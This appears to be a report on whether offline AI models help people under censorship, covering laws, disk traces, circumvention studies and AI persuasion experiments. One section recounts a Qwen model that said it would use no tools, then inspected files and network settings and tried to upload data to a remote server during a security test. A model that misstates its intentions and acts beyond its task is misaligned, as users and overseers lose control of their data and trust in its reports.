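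Most of these laws do not clearly cover questions to a local model. Russia's law concerns internet searches, so a Russian who asks an offline model about a banned book is probably not breaking it, but could break it by searching for the book online. In China, a student who uses a VPN to download a model risks a fine for using the VPN, though the rules on AI services do not appear to cover her private use of the model.

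China rarely punishes ordinary VPN users, but it occasionally punishes someone severely. In 2017 a court sentenced Wu Xiangyang, who sold VPN services, to five and a half years in prison. In 2023 police in Chengde confiscated more than a million yuan that a programmer had earned from a foreign company while using a VPN. Such cases may deter people who hear about them, even if the chance of punishment is very small.

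### Whether anyone has been punished for using a local model

No government is publicly known to have punished someone for having a local language model or asking it questions. Such cases may have gone unreported, because China, Iran and North Korea do not publish complete arrest records. A court might also punish someone for a banned essay without mentioning that a model helped write it.

In the closest known cases, people published something or ran a public service. In 2023 police in China's Gansu province detained a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to write false news about a train crash. ChatGPT is a hosted model, and the police acted because he had spread the story.

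But a government could make possessing a model a crime. In February 2025 the British government proposed up to five years in prison for possessing AI tools designed to create images of child sexual abuse. A bill introduced in the US Senate that January would have banned imports of Chinese AI, and critics warned that people could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek. Neither proposal concerned political information, but a censoring government could write a similar law against "uncensored" models.

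Such a law would be hard to enforce against someone who stays offline. It would be more useful for punishing people the police already wanted to arrest, since finding a file on a laptop is easier than proving that its owner organised a protest.

### What a local model leaves on the computer

Two popular free programs for running local models, Ollama and LM Studio, leave traces that a search could find. LM Studio saves conversations on the disk, and Ollama's text-based version keeps a history of the user's questions. A deleted conversation can remain on the disk until other data overwrites it. Disk encryption protects a laptop that is switched off, unless its owner has to give the police her password.

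The model is also evidence. Altered models often have "uncensored" in their file names, which an inspector might notice without knowing anything about AI. The user can rename the file, but its size would still make it easy to find.

Ollama and LM Studio can also connect to the internet on their own, according to Zahn's *Ollama und LM Studio*. An update check need not include the user's questions, but her internet provider can usually see which website the program contacts. Ollama also offers models that run on remote servers, so a user who selects one by mistake sends her question to a company. Zahn recommends switching off the cloud features. Keeping the computer offline prevents all of these connections.

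### When an agent connects to the internet

An agent's tools can send data off the device even when the model runs locally. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, is the original account of an upload that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted during a security test.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, describes what it did instead:

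1. It stated in its written reasoning that it would not use any tools.
2. It listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the computer had, and read its network settings.
3. It tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, then checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload failed because the test computer had no internet access. When Cohere repeated the request, the model wrote a normal rule.

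Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model tried to contact an address where cloud servers get temporary access keys. These figures do not measure how often a user would see this, because Cohere had supplied the start of the suspicious command.

Cohere left the cause open, but Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that researchers cited by TechCrunch thought the behavior was more likely a leftover from training than intentional. Zahn notes that critics have questioned Cohere's method. Cohere also sells competing models, so it benefits if companies distrust Alibaba's. Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that, as of 27 October, Alibaba had not commented and the model had more than three million downloads.

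The risk to one user is small but could add up. Suppose that an activist's agent makes 50 calls a day, or 18,250 a year. If one call in 100,000 led to an upload attempt, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be

1 − e^(−18,250 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 17%

Cohere gave one in 100,000 as an upper limit, so the true figure could be much lower, and the rate may differ outside its tests. The harm would depend on which file was uploaded. A test string reveals little, but an agent with access to an activist's documents could upload a list of members.

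Gladstein's dissidents cannot always avoid this by disconnecting, because an agent that contacts people or updates a website needs the internet. They can restrict the agent's tools to approved sites, but it is easy to set up this restriction incorrectly. Bartlett tried two settings that should have blocked his test agent, and both let it connect to the internet. He advises users to try to connect from inside the agent before they trust its settings.

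### What it would cost to lock every computer

North Korea can lock its phones partly because it has so few. The country has an estimated 6.5 to 7 million mobile subscriptions, and Chinese manufacturers supply nearly all the handsets. Buyers need police permission to get a phone, and only phones sold under domestic brands work on the network. The government can therefore change the software before anyone buys the phone.

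Even North Korea does not want to give up useful technology, and it has allowed digital commerce to grow on devices it controls. It disabled Wi-Fi on phones after people used an embassy's connection to reach the internet in 2014. Wi-Fi returned to part of Pyongyang in 2018, but only for approved devices with a special SIM card and a password. *More Than Smartphones* (Williams, 2026) reports that even street food stalls in the capital now accept payments by phone.

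China has far more devices, and its companies need computers that can run new software. In 2009 the government ordered manufacturers to include a filtering program called Green Dam with every new personal computer. Researchers at the University of Michigan found security flaws in the program that could have let a website take over a user's computer. After objections from computer makers, internet users and the US government, China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

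Locking computers today would also interfere with China's plans for AI. Programmers have to run unapproved code to test what they write, and many Chinese companies run open-weight models on their own machines. The government could exempt approved companies and universities, but their staff and students could then use local models and copy them for others. Some of the North Koreans who broke into their own phones had learned to program at a state university or in a government job.

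A government could lock phones but not computers, which would harm software companies much less than locking both. Many people in poorer countries own a phone but no computer. Locking phones would keep local models from most of the population, though people with laptops could still run them.

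## Whether access to uncensored information changes beliefs and behaviour

Most people who can get around censorship cheaply do not use that access to read political news. Those who start reading it tend to continue, and their views of the government change. This evidence comes from studies of circumvention tools, blocked websites and foreign television. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they gave people under censorship an offline model and tracked what they asked it or came to believe.

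### What Beijing students did with free access

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Chen and Yang (2019) describe in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They followed about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities for 18 months. According to Chen and Yang's 2018 draft, which gives the details, 331 of the students already used a tool to get past the Great Firewall. The researchers divided the other 1,476 at random into four groups:

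| | No encouragement | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 185 | 328 |
| Free tool | 313 | 650 |

The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, the researchers sent students newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from China's. For the next two, they sent four quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. The answers were on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

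Free access did very little by itself. Only 55% of students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, although 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated that within a week. About 27% of those who activated the tool then hardly used it. Among the active users, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites. For every 1,000 students given the tool, that leaves at most

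1,000 × 0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05 ≈ 20 regular readers

The active users averaged 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang could not see what students read on those four sites, so some students may have come across political content there. But their total time on foreign sites did not rise when censored news broke.

The quizzes increased how much students read, and the effect lasted after the payments stopped. The newsletters made no visible difference. Students who had received both the tool and the encouragement later read the New York Times for an average of 3.4 extra minutes a week, counting those who never activated the tool as zero. Paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. The encouraged students read for 157% longer than usual in the week that the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore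 companies, became news. At the end of the experiment, 23% of them paid to keep the tool.

Almost all the students knew that China censored the internet, but they underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. Fear probably didn't hold them back, since a payment of $2.50 was enough to change their behaviour. They also knew that the software recorded their visits to foreign sites, and most of them still used it to look at pornography.

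This somewhat weakens the argument that people will want local models for privacy. Privacy matters a great deal to Gladstein's activists, but it may attract few students who were not especially afraid. But the experiment ended in April 2017, and its subjects were mostly from one elite university. Fear may well matter more in Xinjiang or North Korea.

### What the students came to believe

Students who had both the tool and the encouragement learned more about censored events, answering 0.9 more questions correctly out of seven. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points (about 21%) lower on a scale from 0 to 10. They also expected China's economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, about 0.9 percentage points less than other students expected.

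Chen and Yang also calculated a *persuasion rate*, the share of people without a particular view at the start who adopt it because of what they read or watch. The median across all outcomes was about 45%. An earlier study estimated a rate of roughly 3–8% for the American channel Fox News. New information may have more effect on people who have heard only one side.

The students' beliefs did not always become more accurate. The students grew more optimistic about the American economy, which moved their growth forecasts further from the actual rate.

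The share of students intending to apply to graduate schools abroad also rose, by 13.5 percentage points from a base of 21.1%. But the students were no more likely to report taking part in protests or voting in local elections. If this is typical, access may lead more people to leave the country than to challenge the government. The students reported their own plans and actions, and about a quarter of the sample dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in each group.

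The information did not spread far either. A student who knew about a censored event had about a 12% chance of informing a roommate without access. If each of the 20 regular readers knew about the event and had three such roommates, about seven more people would learn of it (20 × 3 × 0.12). Some roommates could not ask about the event because they had not heard of it, and others may have thought it risky to bring up.

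From these results, Chen and Yang estimated that giving every student the tool would raise the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points. Encouraging every student as well would bring the share to 98%. Yang told the American Economic Association that supplying information was only part of the problem and that "we need to tell people where to look." The estimate assumes that the government would not respond, which seems unlikely if a whole university started reading banned news.

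### When a block or a crisis creates demand

Demand can also rise without payments. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, Roberts and the political scientist William Hobbs used public data to study how users responded. About 53% of Instagram users whose posts gave a location in mainland China kept using it, which required a VPN or something similar. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

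Most of these people were not looking for politics. New Twitter accounts from China appeared at several times the usual rate, and nearly 80% of the accounts newcomers first followed were about entertainment, the arts or sport. But by their second day, the newcomers were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those about the 1989 crackdown, also jumped. Hobbs and Roberts call this a *gateway effect*, in which people get a tool for one purpose and then come across other banned material.

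The effect was still visible three years later. Among the Twitter users who discussed Liu Xiaobo when he died in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as in an ordinary week. The increase came from the number of newcomers, since sign-ups that week had been about six times the normal rate and each newcomer was only about half as likely as other users to discuss him.

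The COVID-19 lockdowns of early 2020 had a similar effect, as Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*. The number of people posting to Twitter in Chinese from mainland locations rose by about 40% at first and stayed about 10% higher. The researchers roughly estimate that 320,000 people joined Twitter because of the crisis. Exiled activists and independent journalists gained far more followers than they otherwise would have, and nearly nine in ten of those followers were still following them a year later.

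People under lockdown everywhere read more, so Chang and colleagues compared Wikipedia in several languages. They measured how views of pages about a country's past leaders changed relative to views of other pages:

| Language | Change during lockdown |
|---|---|
| Chinese | +42% |
| German | +21% |
| Italian | +17% |
| Russian | −10% |
| Persian | −18% |

Wikipedia was already accessible in the other countries, so readers there had not been blocked from reading about their history on the site. The German and Italian increases suggest that part of the Chinese increase came from ordinary curiosity about leaders during a crisis. The figures also include Chinese speakers outside China.

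Neither study measured whether people's opinions changed. Chang and colleagues point out that the newcomers also gained access to Western media, which carry plenty of negative news about the United States and other democracies. Some readers may have thought better of China's government as a result.

### West German television

Foreign media can even increase support for an authoritarian government, as *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found in communist East Germany. West German television reached most of the country, but hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district. The study used this difference in reception to analyse a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, which an East German institute had conducted less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. About 64% of respondents in Dresden never watched West German television, compared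 with 2% elsewhere.

A simple comparison of viewers and non-viewers would be misleading, because people who dislike a government may be more likely to seek out foreign programmes. Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead, since hardly anyone could choose where to live:

effect of watching = difference in support between places ÷ difference in the share who watched

For example, suppose people outside Dresden scored 0.14 points higher on a four-point scale of support than people in Dresden, and the share who watched was 66 percentage points higher outside Dresden. The effect of watching would then be 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.21 points. This calculation works only if Dresden was otherwise similar to the rest of the country. Its housing, consumer spending and votes in the 1946 elections were all fairly typical.

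Watching West German television increased East Germans' support for their regime by 11–15%, probably because they watched it mainly for entertainment. It made them noticeably more satisfied with their leisure time, in a country with few restaurants, cinemas or clubs. Seeing unemployment and crime in the West may also have increased their support, but the evidence for this was weaker.

What people watch probably matters too. In a dissertation, Hartmann used the same differences in reception and found that Western reporting on pollution could make East Germans more concerned about it and affect whether they joined environmental groups.

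### What carries over to a local model

A local model makes it easier to ask about a banned subject. A student can ask who Liu Xiaobo was, have an unfamiliar term explained, and then ask why the government imprisoned him. The model can fit its answers to what she already knows, unlike an article in a foreign newspaper.

But the Beijing students' tool was already free and easy to use, and most of them still did not read foreign news. Newsletters about where to find it did not help either. The students had to read some of it before they saw its value, and a model on a laptop gives its owner no particular reason to start reading.

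The gateway effect offers some hope here, because people may install a local model for homework or programming, just as Instagram users got VPNs to look at photos. Once they have it, they only have to type a sentence to ask a political question. However, Twitter showed its new users posts and accounts they had not asked for, while a model mostly responds to questions. An answer about China's economic reforms might mention 1989, but people who have never heard of an event cannot ask about it by name. If they are using a Chinese model, they may also get the official account.

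The Beijing students spent the most time on the New York Times when it covered events that Chinese media had left out. An offline local model also lacks this kind of news, because its knowledge stops before the events happen.

The East German result also suggests that people may use local models mostly for stories, games and help with schoolwork, and feel slightly better about life under censorship as a result. This seems less likely in China, where people already have plenty of entertainment, than in North Korea or during a long internet shutdown.

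### Experiments on AI and opinion

Talking with a language model can change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

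The 1-point result gives little support to Berg's expectation that private conversations change how people think even when they are not about politics. It is also weak evidence that Chinese models that slip official views into their answers have little effect on users' beliefs. Asking a model to make the case against the official account of 1989 is closer to the open conversation, which had a large effect.

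Neither experiment tested offline users under censorship, and the effects on them could be larger or smaller. The high persuasion rate in Beijing suggests that people who have heard only one side may change their minds more easily. But people who grew up with state media may distrust a foreign model, and a small model on a laptop may be less persuasive than a leading hosted one. A slant that has little effect in eight weeks could also have more over several years if nothing else users read contradicts it.

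Roberts told Truex that studies of messages aimed at particular people had not found large effects so far, but that such messages could still matter if they influenced a few very important people, which an average could miss. A local model could likewise matter if it changed the mind of one future organiser.

### Private knowledge and common knowledge

Suppose a hundred students live in the same building, and each would join a march if she expected at least 30 others to come. All of them have learned from their own laptops that the police killed protesters in 1989, and all are angry about it. But each guesses that only five others feel the same way, so nobody goes. Every student knows about the killings, but this is not *common knowledge*, which would also require everyone to know that the others know, to know that the others know this too, and so on.

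If somebody read an account of the 1989 killings aloud in the canteen, the students would see who else was listening and how the others reacted, even if they learned nothing new about the killings. Seeing this may be enough to get 30 of them to march, and it helps to explain why Chinese censors try so hard to stop people organising.

The problem is worse when people hide their real opinions in public. The economist Timur Kuran, whose work Liu and colleagues draw on, calls this *preference falsification*. People can safely ask a local model questions because it is private, but the same privacy hides them from potential allies.

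The student could use a model to learn about other people's opinions. For example, about 69% of the Beijing students said before the experiment that they did not completely trust the central government, and the figure was nearly the same when the researchers used a method that hid each person's answer. If the model had this information, she could learn from it that such doubts were common. But she would still not know whether her neighbours had heard the figure or would take any risks.

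Chen and Yang found that informed students tended to overestimate how much others knew about censored events. That belief might make them more confident, but it might also stop them from telling anyone, since they assume everyone has already heard. The informed students did not report protesting more.

Even media that many people watch together may not start a protest. The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, describes a later article in which Kern compared East German counties with and without West German television. Kern found no support for the view, held by many scholars, that the revolution of 1989 spread partly because these broadcasts showed the protests. His comparison might have missed an effect on the whole country, though, because viewers could tell friends and relatives in the counties without reception what they had seen.

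### What organisers can do with a model

People who think local models matter for protest can reply that the average student is the wrong person to study. Organisers already want banned information and know some of the people they hope to mobilise, but, as Gladstein argues, they lack staff. Even if only 20 students in 1,000 care enough to read foreign news, a model that saves those 20 people weeks of work could be important.

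An organiser might have 400 pages of local government contracts and suspect that an official gave land to his relatives. A model running on her laptop could go through the documents, pick out the companies that appear most often, and draft a one-page summary. She would have to check each claim against the contracts, because one invented payment could discredit the rest. If she then posted the summary on a wall, its contents could become common knowledge, because everyone who read it would know that the neighbours could read it too. The model can help her write the summary, but the information cannot become common knowledge while it is only on her screen.

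She still has to find a model that will help her write the poster, and writing it faster does not make it safer to put up.

An organiser might also provide the encouragement most people seem to need. She could give friends a memory stick with a model on it and a few questions to try, much as the quizzes gave the Beijing students a reason to open the New York Times. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works. If the friends tried the questions together, they would also find out who else was interested.
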